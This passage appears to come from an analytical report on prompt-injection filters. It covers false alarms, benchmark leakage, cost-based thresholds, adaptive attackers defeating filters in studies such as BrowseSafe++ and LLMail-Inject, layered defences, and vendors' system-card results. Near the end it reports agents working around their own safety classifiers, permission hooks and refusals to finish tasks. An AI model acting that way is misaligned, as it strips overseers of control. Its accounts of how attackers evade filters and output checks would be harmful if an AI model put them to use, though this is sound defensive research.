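| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 12% | 9% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 5% | 28% |

A NotInject result means little without a catch rate. Li and Liu describe 50% on NotInject as random guessing, but every text in the benchmark is harmless, so a filter that flagged nothing would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3 came close to flagging nothing, and it missed most attacks.

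Newer models do better. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Llama Guard 4 flagged 2.7% of the sentences with three trigger words, Qwen3Guard 3.5% and Granite 10.6%, while LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, flagged none. But these are general safety models, and the caveat about Llama Guard 3 may also apply to some of them.

Texts that people actually wrote are a harder test. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 872 harmless texts on topics such as security and system prompts from public collections of chatbot requests and instructions, and wrote another 600. A second annotator, who couldn't see the first one's labels, agreed on whether a text was harmless in 199 of 200 cases.

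On the ordinary test set, their best classifier reached 0.988 on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate, and flagged only 1.2% of harmless texts. But it flagged 31% of the collected security-related texts and 48% of the ones Shire and Kim had written. These rates would greatly overestimate false alarms in a typical mailbox, but a software company's help desk could receive a lot of such text.

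A different threshold would not fix this. In one training run, 32% of the harmless security-related texts scored 0.9 or more and 63% scored 0.1 or less, so the classifier was confidently wrong about most of those it flagged. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on three types of classifier. No threshold brought the false-alarm rate on the collected texts down to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or above, and the lowest average rate was 23%.

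Shire and Kim then added harmless security-related examples to the training data. This removed nearly all false alarms on the texts they had written, but many remained on those they had collected. PIGuard's 13% false-alarm rate on NotInject may therefore understate its rate on text from other sources, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test and the sentences that Li and Liu used to correct the classifier.

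### Why one filter scores differently from test to test

At its default setting, ProtectAI v2 caught 86% of the attacks in Shire and Kim's main test but 8% of the indirect injections in *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026). Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, assembled about 105,000 texts from 18 datasets. Another open filter, from the company Deepset, caught 99.8% of the attacks in this collection but flagged 82% of the harmless texts.

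Overlap with training data explains some of these differences. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, the Mozilla.ai post, tested open filters on 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables from BIPIA, all containing attacks. PIGuard caught 96% of the email attacks and 94% of the table attacks, and the post recommended it. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 labelled BIPIA texts. These included none of the attacks from BIPIA's test half, but both halves came from the same generator and used the same kinds of email and table.

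Another weakness of the Mozilla.ai test was that its harmless texts were 11,248 prompts from a separate collection rather than emails or tables, so a filter could score well partly by telling the formats apart. PIGuard's published precision implies that it flagged about a quarter of those harmless prompts.

Training a filter on an attack's wording may matter less than training it on similar documents. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52% of the outputs containing those attacks and 56% of the outputs containing the other nine. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent tests. Its training data had no detectable overlap with either test, but did include instructions planted in documents and tool responses.

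A test can be too similar to the training data even when it contains no copied texts. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on a random tenth of the training pool, but 75.5% when the researchers withheld three types of attack from training.

Fomin similarly tested classifiers on whole datasets left out of training. The classifiers, which used a language model's internal calculations, had an AUC of 0.912 on these datasets, compared with 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation. A likely reason is that datasets are easy to tell apart. A separate classifier identified a text's source 96.6% of the time, and many sources contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so recognising the source is often enough to label a text correctly. A buyer should therefore ask which datasets a vendor left out of training entirely.

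A text's format or source label can change a filter's results even when the meaning stays the same. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of the README files (the introductory pages of software projects) in Liu's harmless sample, but only 5.6% after Liu removed the markup for links, tables and badges. Sheltron accepts a label for a text's source. When Liu labelled harmless τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false-positive rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. An operator could get that improvement by changing one setting, but might overlook it. Format can also affect catch rates. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of web pages, they fell by 14 to 16 points when detectors received the pages as Markdown, a plain-text format.

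Subject matter has similar effects. One of Shire and Kim's classifiers caught nearly every attack in medical, legal and financial text but only 44% in text about code. It also flagged about a quarter of harmless legal passages.

*PIShield* (2025) reports extremely high false-positive rates for *DataSentinel* and two other detectors on collections of long texts. This makes it more likely that length also caused *DataSentinel*'s false alarms on CVs.

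Languages other than English have had less attention in these tests. Shire and Kim used only English, and although NotInject includes some Chinese and Russian, its 339 sentences are too few to measure false alarms in each language. A company that receives mail in Polish would have to test a filter on Polish mail.

The tests also differ in what they count as an attack. Fomin counts requests for harmful content as malicious, so a single average would hide how differently a filter handles those requests and injections. ProtectAI v2 caught none of the harmful requests, which isn't a failure because it was built to detect injections. Llama Guard, which Meta trained to catch harmful requests, caught 97% of them but only 27% of indirect injections.

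Prompt Guard 1 shows how much it can matter which label is counted as a detection. It has separate labels for injections and jailbreaks, and Jacob and colleagues noticed that it classed a simple greeting as an injection. Its developers told them that the "jailbreak" label was closer to what they meant by prompt injection. Using that label, Jacob and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 2.9% and a catch rate of 23% at the default threshold. Li and Liu measured a false-positive rate of 73% and a catch rate of 97% on other texts, probably because they counted the "injection" label as well.

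A judge's results also depend on the definition in its prompt. Fomin tested one model with four differently worded prompts on 10,054 texts. One wording caught 11% of indirect injections with a false-positive rate of 1.4%, and another caught 93% with a false-positive rate of 18.9%. The second also flagged 91% of BIPIA's clean emails, so it would be useless for filtering a mailbox.

Liu's judges had instructions not to flag ordinary requests between people, and one judge caught only 1% of the BIPIA attacks that try to change how the model answers the user's question. Almost every filter did badly on attacks that ask for an unrelated task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of these, the next best filter caught 39%, and the rest caught at most 20%.

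### The threshold that costs least

Operators who have tested a filter on their own texts still have to set the threshold. The best setting depends on how common attacks are and how much harm missed attacks and false alarms each cause.

Let *p* be the share of texts that are attacks. For a given score *s*, let *f*₁(*s*) be how often attacks receive that score and *f*₀(*s*) how often harmless texts do. The likelihood ratio, *f*₁(*s*) / *f*₀(*s*), is how many times as likely an attack is to receive that score as a harmless text is.

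Among texts with that score, attacks and harmless texts occur in the proportion *p* × *f*₁(*s*) to (1 − *p*) × *f*₀(*s*). Flagging a text costs something only if it is harmless, and passing it costs something only if it is an attack. Flagging is therefore cheaper on average when

(1 − *p*) × *f*₀(*s*) × cost of a false alarm < *p* × *f*₁(*s*) × cost of a miss

Rearranging gives the rule. Flag the text when

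*f*₁(*s*) / *f*₀(*s*) > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm / (*p* × cost of a miss)

Flagging a text requires about ten times stronger evidence if attacks become ten times rarer or a false alarm becomes ten times more harmful. If a miss becomes ten times more harmful, a tenth of the evidence is enough.

Suppose two companies each receive the million texts with 100 attacks, and a false alarm costs either of them £1 of staff time. The first company's assistant sends replies by itself, so a missed attack costs £5,000 on average. The second company's assistant only writes drafts, and a miss costs £100. The costs are invented, but the catch rates are those of the larger PromptShield:

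| Setting | Total cost if a miss costs £5,000 | Total cost if a miss costs £100 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | £500,000 | £10,000 |
| 1% false positives | £36,000 | £10,500 |
| 0.5% | £66,000 | £6,200 |
| 0.1% | £174,000 | £4,500 |
| 0.05% | £263,000 | £5,700 |

The first company should choose the 1% setting, or possibly a looser one. The second should choose 0.1%. At 1%, it would lose more money than with no filter.

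The rule explains why the two companies differ. Raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.5% catches another 22.5% of the attacks and flags another 0.4% of the harmless texts. An attack is therefore about 56 times as likely as a harmless text to be among the newly flagged texts. That ratio is high enough for the first company, which needs only 2 to justify flagging a text, but too low for the second, which needs 100.

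The average cost of a miss depends on both the damage a successful attack would do and the chance that an attack succeeds once it has passed the filter. If a successful attack would cause £50,000 of damage but only one in ten succeeds after passing the filter, a miss costs £5,000 on average. A company should therefore reconsider its threshold if it switches to a model that resists twice as many attacks, or removes the assistant's ability to send messages.

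Published rankings often assume different costs from those of the two companies. *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, from the consultancy Wavestone, compares filters from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Lakera and open projects in their default configurations. It ranks them by F1 to give false positives and missed attacks equal weight. Equal weighting would suit neither company, because a missed attack costs the first 5,000 times as much as a false alarm and the second 100 times as much.

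### Why one published threshold would not work

Companies with identical costs would still need different thresholds for different filters. Jacob and colleagues had to raise Prompt Guard 1's threshold to 0.99988 to bring its false-positive rate down to about 1%. On Shire and Kim's data, the threshold that gave the best F1 was 0.002 for ProtectAI v2 and 0.986 for another open filter.

Retraining a classifier can change its best threshold even when the design stays the same. Shire and Kim trained the same classifier five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, and the best thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Each version worked about equally well at its own best threshold. A vendor that retrained its filter could therefore make a customer's threshold wrong without changing anything else about the product.

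A threshold chosen for one kind of text may also work less well on another. For the version of PromptShield trained without chatbot requests, Jacob and colleagues chose a threshold that gave a false-positive rate of 0.05% on application data. The same threshold gave a rate of 0.32% on chatbot requests. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the Gate AI evaluation measures how well thresholds transfer by fixing one at a low false-positive rate and leaving out one dataset at a time.

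The operator can instead set the threshold using its own texts. *PVDetector* (2026) does this for each agent separately, using 100 harmless queries to keep the false-positive rate at or below 1%. The method is sensible, but the sample is too small. Even if a filter flags none of 100 harmless texts, its true false-positive rate could be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To support a claim of 0.1%, the filter would have to flag none of about 3,000 harmless texts. The furniture company's mailbox receives that many emails in two days, though someone would have to check any that the filter flagged.

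The share of attacks is harder to measure. If one email in 10,000 is an attack, the company would have to read about 30,000 to find three. The share also depends on what the company counts as an attack. Fewer than a tenth of the hidden injections in the hireEZ CVs contained an instruction. Under the cost rule, a company that counts only instructions therefore needs more than ten times as much evidence as one that counts all hidden text before it flags a CV, even if both use the same filter and have the same costs.

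## How filters hold up when the attacker adapts

The catch rates so far come from attacks written in advance, but a real attacker can see an attempt fail, change it and try again. *BrowseSafe++*, published in October 2026, tests a filter under both conditions. On 1,024 web-browsing tasks, the filter blocked 94.53% of the pages that carried the original attacks. But when the attacker could revise each attack and try up to 64 times per task, the filter reduced the attack success rate only from 93.55% to 84.18%.

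### The BrowseSafe++ test

Researchers from the AI search company Perplexity, Purdue University and Rutgers University built the benchmark from 38,675 pairs of web pages. Each pair contains the same page with and without an injection. Most of the injections (32,187) come from real websites that a browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers left the injections unchanged and rewrote the pages around them to protect people's privacy.

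BrowseSafe-Guard, a filter with 0.8 billion parameters, was trained on 29,500 of the pairs. It does well by the usual measures. On the remaining pages, in Markdown format, it reached an F1 of 0.933 and flagged 7.4% of the clean pages. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 16 other models tested, reached 0.913 and flagged 15.1%.

The agent in the adaptive test was Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The filter checked each page before the agent read it and replaced a flagged page with a notice, after which the agent carried on with its task. The first attempt on each task used the original injection. After each failure, an attacking system revised the injection in response to what the agent had done. A separate program decided whether the attack had reached its goal, by checking the agent's answer and any changes it had made in the sandbox. The researchers ran the same tasks with and without the filter:

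| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success on the first attempt | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| The same, for attacks meant to change something | 82.13% | 66.67% |
| Average attempts needed | 9.73 | 16.98 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The filter helps less the more attempts the attacker makes. It prevents about two thirds of successes on the first attempt, a quarter within eight attempts and a tenth within 64. The average number of attempts counts a task as 64 if the attacker never succeeded on it.

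The filter helped most when the attacker wanted the agent to change something, such as a file or a message. When the attacker only wanted a false answer, 91.29% of attacks on the filtered agent still succeeded. Of the 862 successful attacks on the filtered agent, 848 used pages the filter had let through. The other 14 succeeded even though the filter blocked the page, in some cases because the attacker's goal was to disrupt the task. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might well not have noticed the attack.

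The test covers only one agent and one filter, and the filter checked pages only as Markdown. On HTML pages the same filter reached an F1 of 0.983 and flagged only 1.35% of clean pages, so it might have withstood the attack longer there. The attacker also had advantages that a stranger usually lacks. It received a detailed account of why each attempt had failed, it could start again from the same point, and nobody was watching for repeated failures. However, 64 attempts is a small number for a program, and success against the filtered agent was still rising, from 69.63% after 16 attempts to 84.18% after 64, so more attempts could raise it further.

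The choice of model mattered more than the filter. Given 64 attempts against agents with no filter, the same attacking system succeeded on 30.66% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% with GPT-5.5 and 95.41% with Kimi K2. For attacks meant to change something, the rate for Sonnet 5 was 7.90%. An operator using Flash-Lite would have gained far more protection by switching to Sonnet 5 than by adding the filter.

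### Why a fixed test set does not predict this

The original injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks with GPT-5.5, 0.59% with Kimi K2 and 2.05% with Sonnet 5. An operator who tested only with those injections would have ranked Sonnet 5 as the weakest of the three models, although it resisted the adaptive attacker best.

A catch rate is an average over a particular list of attacks. Suppose a filter catches 99 of the 100 attacks on a list. If attackers picked from the list at random, the filter would stop 99% of their attempts. But an adaptive attacker only has to find the one attack that gets through, and can then keep using it, which makes the catch rate against that attacker zero. The 99% figure doesn't measure how hard that attack is to find.

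*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is often easy to find an injection that gets past a filter. Most defences judge whether a text resembles known injections, so an attacker, who controls the text, can change whatever the filter reacts to while keeping the same goal. Rewriting the injection doesn't change the user's task, so He and colleagues argue that a defence should check whether the agent's next action follows from that task.

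Their measurements support the view that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, but probably exaggerate the difference. They tested seven defences, including Prompt Guard and PIGuard, with a small Qwen model as the agent. For each defence, they took the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive one. Averaged across defences, the success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on only 40, which the researchers had selected as vulnerable, so the choice of cases may explain some of the increase.

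Two earlier studies found much larger failures. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) got past all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50% against each.

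Filters did no better than the other defences. Nasr and colleagues report attack success rates above 90% against filters from Protect AI, Meta and Google, and 71% against PIGuard. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, a trained classifier caught 61% of the original attacks, but after the attacks were adapted, it caught 1% with one agent and 10% with the other. These results are close to worst cases, because Nasr and colleagues let the attacker see the filter's score, and Zhan and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defences. Zhan and colleagues also used only 100 cases and two small models that are now old.

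A low success rate on fixed attacks may not be due to the defence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any filter would have looked nearly perfect. Adapting the attack to one defence, DRIFT, more than doubled the success rate with each model tested, but the highest result was still only 9.0%. An adaptive test reveals less when its attacker is weak. In *BrowseSafe++*, a different attacker succeeded on 78.81% of tasks with Haiku 4.5, though without DRIFT.

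For the same reason, a failed attack proves little. *RAISED* describes an adaptive attack on its own defence in which the attacking program never got a useful signal to improve on. The paper rightly doesn't present this as evidence of robustness. Many papers don't test adaptive attacks at all. Shire and Kim, for example, explicitly leave adaptive attackers out of their benchmark.

Fixed test sets also go out of date even when no one is targeting a particular filter. *BrowseSafe++* classifies each injection from a live website by type, goal and position on the page. It had recorded 481 combinations by the end of 2025 and 614 by late September 2026. A filter tested only on the 2025 collection would not have been tested on the 133 first seen later.

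### How repeated tries add up

Suppose each attempt has the same chance *q* of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *q*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If a filter reduces *q*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 10% to 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts still has a 63% chance of at least one success. With 300 attempts, the chance is 95%. The attacker now needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which is a real benefit if each attempt is expensive or risky, but a small one if a program can send emails for almost nothing.

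Real attempts are seldom independent. The table applies the formula to the filtered agent in *BrowseSafe++*, using its first-attempt success rate of 1.37% as *q*:

| Attempts | Success predicted by the formula | Success measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37% | 1.37% |
| 8 | 10.4% | 60.35% |
| 16 | 19.8% | 69.63% |
| 64 | 58.6% | 84.18% |

The attacker did far better than the formula predicts because it improved after each failure. Its progress then slowed, presumably because the remaining tasks were harder. If its chance of success had stayed at the average implied by the first eight attempts, it would have succeeded on more than 99.9% of tasks within 64 attempts. The formula is a useful warning that small risks accumulate, but an operator can't use it with a vendor's single-attempt figure to predict how long a filter will last.

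Attackers are more likely to succeed if they vary a prompt than if they resend it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates the chance of at least one success in ten attempts at 99.6% with varied prompts and 93.6% with a single repeated prompt. The estimates come from a very small model that followed about half of the injected instructions, so only the direction of the difference is likely to hold for other models.

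### What a second filter adds

Adding a second filter helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two filters that check the same input. If their miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share of attacks that both miss is

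*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the product that independence would give. The second is the penalty for failing on the same attacks.

Two studies make it possible to compare the product with what filters actually missed. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on proposed agent actions, including 560 that the checks should have blocked. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) is the closest public equivalent to an attack on the furniture company's mailbox. It describes a contest in which 839 people tried to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised message. The organisers, mostly from Microsoft, later ran several filters on the 25,323 first-phase attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool. One filter, TaskTracker, looks for changes in a model's internal calculations after it reads an email.

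| Filters | Misses if independent | Misses measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models as judges | 1.1% | 5.2% | Yang |
| Pattern rules and a judge | 1.4% | 1.3% | Yang |
| Text classifier and TaskTracker | 9.5% | 11.0% | Abdelnabi and colleagues |
| Text classifier, two versions of TaskTracker and a judge | 0.007% | 0.2% | Abdelnabi and colleagues |

Each of the two judges in the first row missed 10.5% of the actions on its own, so the measured result implies a correlation of about 0.44 between their misses. The rules and the judge in the second row failed almost independently, probably because they work so differently. An operator who already has a judge would therefore gain more from adding rules than from adding a second judge. In the last row, multiplying the miss rates predicts about two missed attacks out of 25,323, but the filters missed about 50. That is still a very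 good result, though about 30 times worse than predicted.

Yang's encouraging result for rules came from a fixed collection of actions, with nobody trying to defeat the rules. Yang warns that someone who knows the rules could get a harmful action past all of them. Even without an adapting attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked in one outside collection.

An adaptive attacker also doesn't have to defeat each filter separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that testing filters individually can't predict how the whole system will hold up under attack, because each layer can change what the next one receives. They tested jailbreak defences on older models and found that results also depended on the kind of attack. With their best filter in place, one kind succeeded 3% of the time, while another succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the budget.

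The evidence from attacks on complete systems is mixed. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined. In the second phase of the email contest, however, nobody beat the full set of defences around GPT-4o-mini in five weeks, with more than 90,000 submissions across all the challenges. Entrants couldn't see the assistant's replies, and by then the organisers had strengthened several defences at once and added a list that blocked close variants of earlier attacks, so the result can't be attributed to combining defences alone.

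Adding filters also increases false alarms. If three filters each flag 1% of harmless emails, and flag different ones, the furniture company would have about 60 false alarms a day instead of 20. Defences can also interfere with each other. *DefenseComposer* (2026) examined 38 harmless tasks that failed in a system with four defences. In 30, the failure came from the combination, for example because one defence had rewritten the text before another checked it. In only six did one of the defences cause the same failure by itself.

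### The output check that held

One kind of filter had no recorded failures in a long adaptive test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) reports the experiment, which covered nine configurations and more than 20,000 attacks. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and one has a University of Michigan address. The paper recommends the company's tools by name.

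The target was a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's built-in safety filters turned off. Its system prompt contained three secrets, including an access token. An attacking program sent ten attacks per round and learned from the responses. Each configuration except the undefended one ran until it had leaked nearly everything or completed 500 rounds.

| Configuration | Result |
|---|---|
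| No defence | Leaked everything within 25 rounds |
| Input filter (patterns and an LLM classifier) | Near-total leak in round 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | Near-total leak in round 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | Near-total leak in round 84 |
| Instructions ranked by priority | Near-total leak in round 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | Near-total leak in round 277 |
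| All defences except the output check | Minor leaks in 23 of 5,000 attacks |
| Output check alone | No recorded leak |
| All defences together | No recorded leak |

The output check was ordinary code that blocked any response containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues ran each of the two configurations that included this check three more times and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, the paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would total 30,000.

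The task suited this check unusually well because the operator knew beforehand what responses must not contain, as with a search for payment-card numbers in outgoing replies, and could compare each response with a short, fixed list. The code would also block the same response whatever the attacker had persuaded the model to do.

The scoring also favoured the check, because the program that counted leaks looked for exact text too. If the model had reworded or encoded a secret, the check would have missed it and the program would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which makes a score of zero much less impressive.

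A password game run by Lakera suggests that disguised leaks do happen. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) analysed a version in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. Players had to enter the correct password to advance, so a disguised leak counted as a success. One level combined a short security instruction with a check for certain strings, and every player who reached the final level had beaten it.

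The claim that only the output check held is also too strong by the standard most operators care about, which is whether secrets leak. Over 5,000 attacks, the system with every other defence leaked fragments of its instructions, or perhaps the chatbot's name, but its worst score was too low for even one of the secrets to have leaked.

The experiment provides no evidence about harmful actions, because the chatbot had no tools. The attacker also typed every attack directly instead of hiding it in an email or web page. If an injected email gets the furniture company's assistant to issue a refund, the request contains no secret string for a check to find, and a fraudulent refund can look exactly like a legitimate one. Ordinary code can still limit what the assistant may do, but somebody has to define those limits, which is much harder than listing secrets.

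The experiment is more useful as evidence that a short test can mislead. After 25 rounds, the configuration with security rules before and after the user's text had leaked only a trivial fragment, with a severity score of 0.05 out of 1. By round 277, the score was 0.95. A buyer who sees a good result should ask how many attempts the attacker had.

### The case for using filters anyway

Defenders can accept all of this and still want a filter. They argue that most attackers are unskilled, that a filter makes skilled ones work harder, and that failed attempts produce alerts. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested, but they accept the first point and consider filters useful for blocking some unsophisticated attacks as one part of a wider defence.

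*BrowseSafe++* supports this, but the gain was small. On the first attempt, the filter reduced the number of tasks where the original injections succeeded from 41 to 14, out of 1,024. The agent resisted most of the other injections without the filter's help. On clean versions of the pages, the filter caused about 68 more of the 1,024 tasks to fail. Attacks are much rarer than harmless pages in ordinary use, so to justify using the filter, an operator would have to consider a successful attack far worse than a failed task.

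The email contest gives better evidence that filters make attacks take more effort. Teams that eventually succeeded first made an average of 89 failed submissions against the text classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the judge. These averages exclude teams that never succeeded, and individual results varied enormously. In the level where entrants had to steal a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried beat the classifier, 32% beat the judge and 17% beat all the defences together.

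Avoiding detection may also make an attack weaker. In the contest's first phase, the assistant called its email tool in response to about 19% of the submissions that the defences flagged, but only 4% of those they missed. Some of the missed submissions may have been poor attempts, but an instruction vague enough to pass a filter may also often be too vague for the assistant to follow.

How much the extra work matters depends on whether a person or a program does it. Five hundred failed emails could discourage a person. In *BrowseSafe++*, a program did the work, and the filter raised the average from about 10 attempts to 17, which would discourage hardly anyone.

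Alerts are the strongest part of the defenders' case because an attacker's failed attempts can reveal the attack early, which is also David C's reason for keeping logs. The adaptive tests mostly don't account for this. The email contest had no penalty for failure, and nobody intervened in *BrowseSafe++*. Pfister and colleagues used recorded attacks from the password game to simulate locking a session after three flags. This stopped 75% of the attacks that the combined defences had missed when they judged each message separately, but it also locked out some legitimate users. Lakera sold filters, so it had an interest in the result, but it published the data.

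That response depends on linking the attempts to one person. A chatbot can lock an account, but someone attacking the furniture company's mailbox can use a new address each time. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page has no session to lock. At the 1% setting, the company would also have about 20 false alarms a day, so an attacker who sent one email a day could easily go unnoticed.

An attacker may be able to practise without setting off the company's alerts, because anyone can download several of the open filters and test attacks on a copy. The company's own model and settings may differ, but attacks often carry over. Abdelnabi and colleagues later tried successful attacks from the contest, unchanged, on models that the entrants had never faced. The attacks worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and about 23% on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. A company that relies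 on alerts needs someone to investigate groups of similar flagged emails, but the most dangerous attack may be a single email that the filter passes.

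## What vendors deploy and what they disclose

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all run assistants or agents that read text from strangers, so they have had to make the choices that the guidance leaves open. All five combine filters with other defences. They differ more in what they publish about the results, which matters to the furniture company because it will probably rent its model from one of them.

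### How the companies combine their defences

OpenAI relies most on the model's own resistance to prompt injection. It trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that learns by practising on other models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), earlier red-teaming methods couldn't keep pace with the models, and the newest models already did so well on common robustness tests that the tests could measure little further improvement.

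OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its safety tests of the new model, describes further defences around the model. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use for misaligned behaviour, which it says takes significant computing power. The Safe Url check on outgoing data now covers OpenAI's browser, its research tool and the apps inside ChatGPT, according to Blockchain News.

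Another layer is a confirmation policy, a set of instructions for when the agent should stop and ask the user, for example before some messages and purchases. OpenAI tested it in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The policy appears to help more when a model makes more errors without it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases without the policy and 7.4% with it. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, and its rate of data leaks barely changed (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it).

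User confirmation is also a weaker defence against injection than it sounds. OpenAI writes the policy, but the model determines whether an action falls under it, so an injection that has already misled the model might also stop it from asking for confirmation. If the furniture company's assistant answers customers by itself, no user is present to confirm anything.

Anthropic likewise trains its models to resist injections and adds safeguards in its products. It is unusually open about whether it sets some of its thresholds to be strict or lenient. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable has the stricter classifiers against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Because the model had become better at cyberattacks, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless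 requests. This fits the rule that a threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. However, these classifiers look for misuse rather than injections, and Anthropic's summary compares their false alarms with those of earlier models without giving figures.

Both companies have found that an agent may work around its own checks. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 getting around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, usually to finish the user's task. In OpenAI's test of the reviewer in Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past a refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. These tests don't measure how many harmful commands the reviewer catches.

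Microsoft set out its approach in July 2025. It hardens the instructions it gives its models, marks untrusted text so the model can tell it apart, and runs a classifier called Prompt Shields. It also uses ordinary code to block known ways of leaking data, along with access controls and requests for the user's consent. Microsoft adds these because marking and classification only make a successful injection less likely, and it wants some protections that don't depend on probability.

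Google described a similar arrangement for Gemini in its office applications in June 2025. Classifiers scan emails and files for malicious content, and Google surrounds the text with reminders for the model to keep to the user's task. Other software removes suspicious links and outside images, and users have to confirm risky actions. Google doesn't expect any one layer to be enough on its own, but argues that the combination makes attacks require more resources and pushes attackers towards methods that are easier to detect.

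Meta gives developers defences to combine themselves. LlamaFirewall supplies the filters, and the "rule of two" limits what an unsupervised agent may do. Of the five vendors, Meta leaves the most decisions to the operator, including the filters' threshold, but its filters are the easiest for outsiders to test.

### Results from the system cards

The results in the table below come partly from the companies and partly from others' accounts of their cards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's August 2026 update, and Cross (2026) covers the October update in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. VentureBeat reports on the card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on Opus 5, and *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of online notes, summarises the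 card for Claude Mythos Preview.

Gray Swan, which appears in several rows, is a security company that collects successful attacks from contests and tests models with them. "Computer use" means the model operates a computer through its screen. The table lists added safeguards where the source for a result describes them.

| Model and setting | Attacks | Attempts | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
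| GPT-5.6 Sol, agents | GPT-Red | 1 | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol, agents | OpenAI's indirect test | 1 | 2.87% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Astra, agents | GPT-Red | 1 | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, agents | Gray Swan collection | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, agents, safeguards on | Gray Swan collection | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8, agents | Gray Swan collection | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
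| Claude Opus 5, agents | Gray Swan collection | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding, safeguards off | Adaptive | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, safeguards off | Adaptive | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, safeguards off | Adaptive | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, safeguards on | Adaptive | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
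| Claude Mythos Preview, computer use | Adaptive | 1 | 0.43% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |

The clearest comparison with and without safeguards is for Opus 4.6. After 200 attempts, the safeguards had reduced the attacker's success rate from 78.6% to 57.1%, a modest reduction of about a quarter. The test may have been very small. These percentages match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, so the safeguards could have made the difference in as few as three scenarios.

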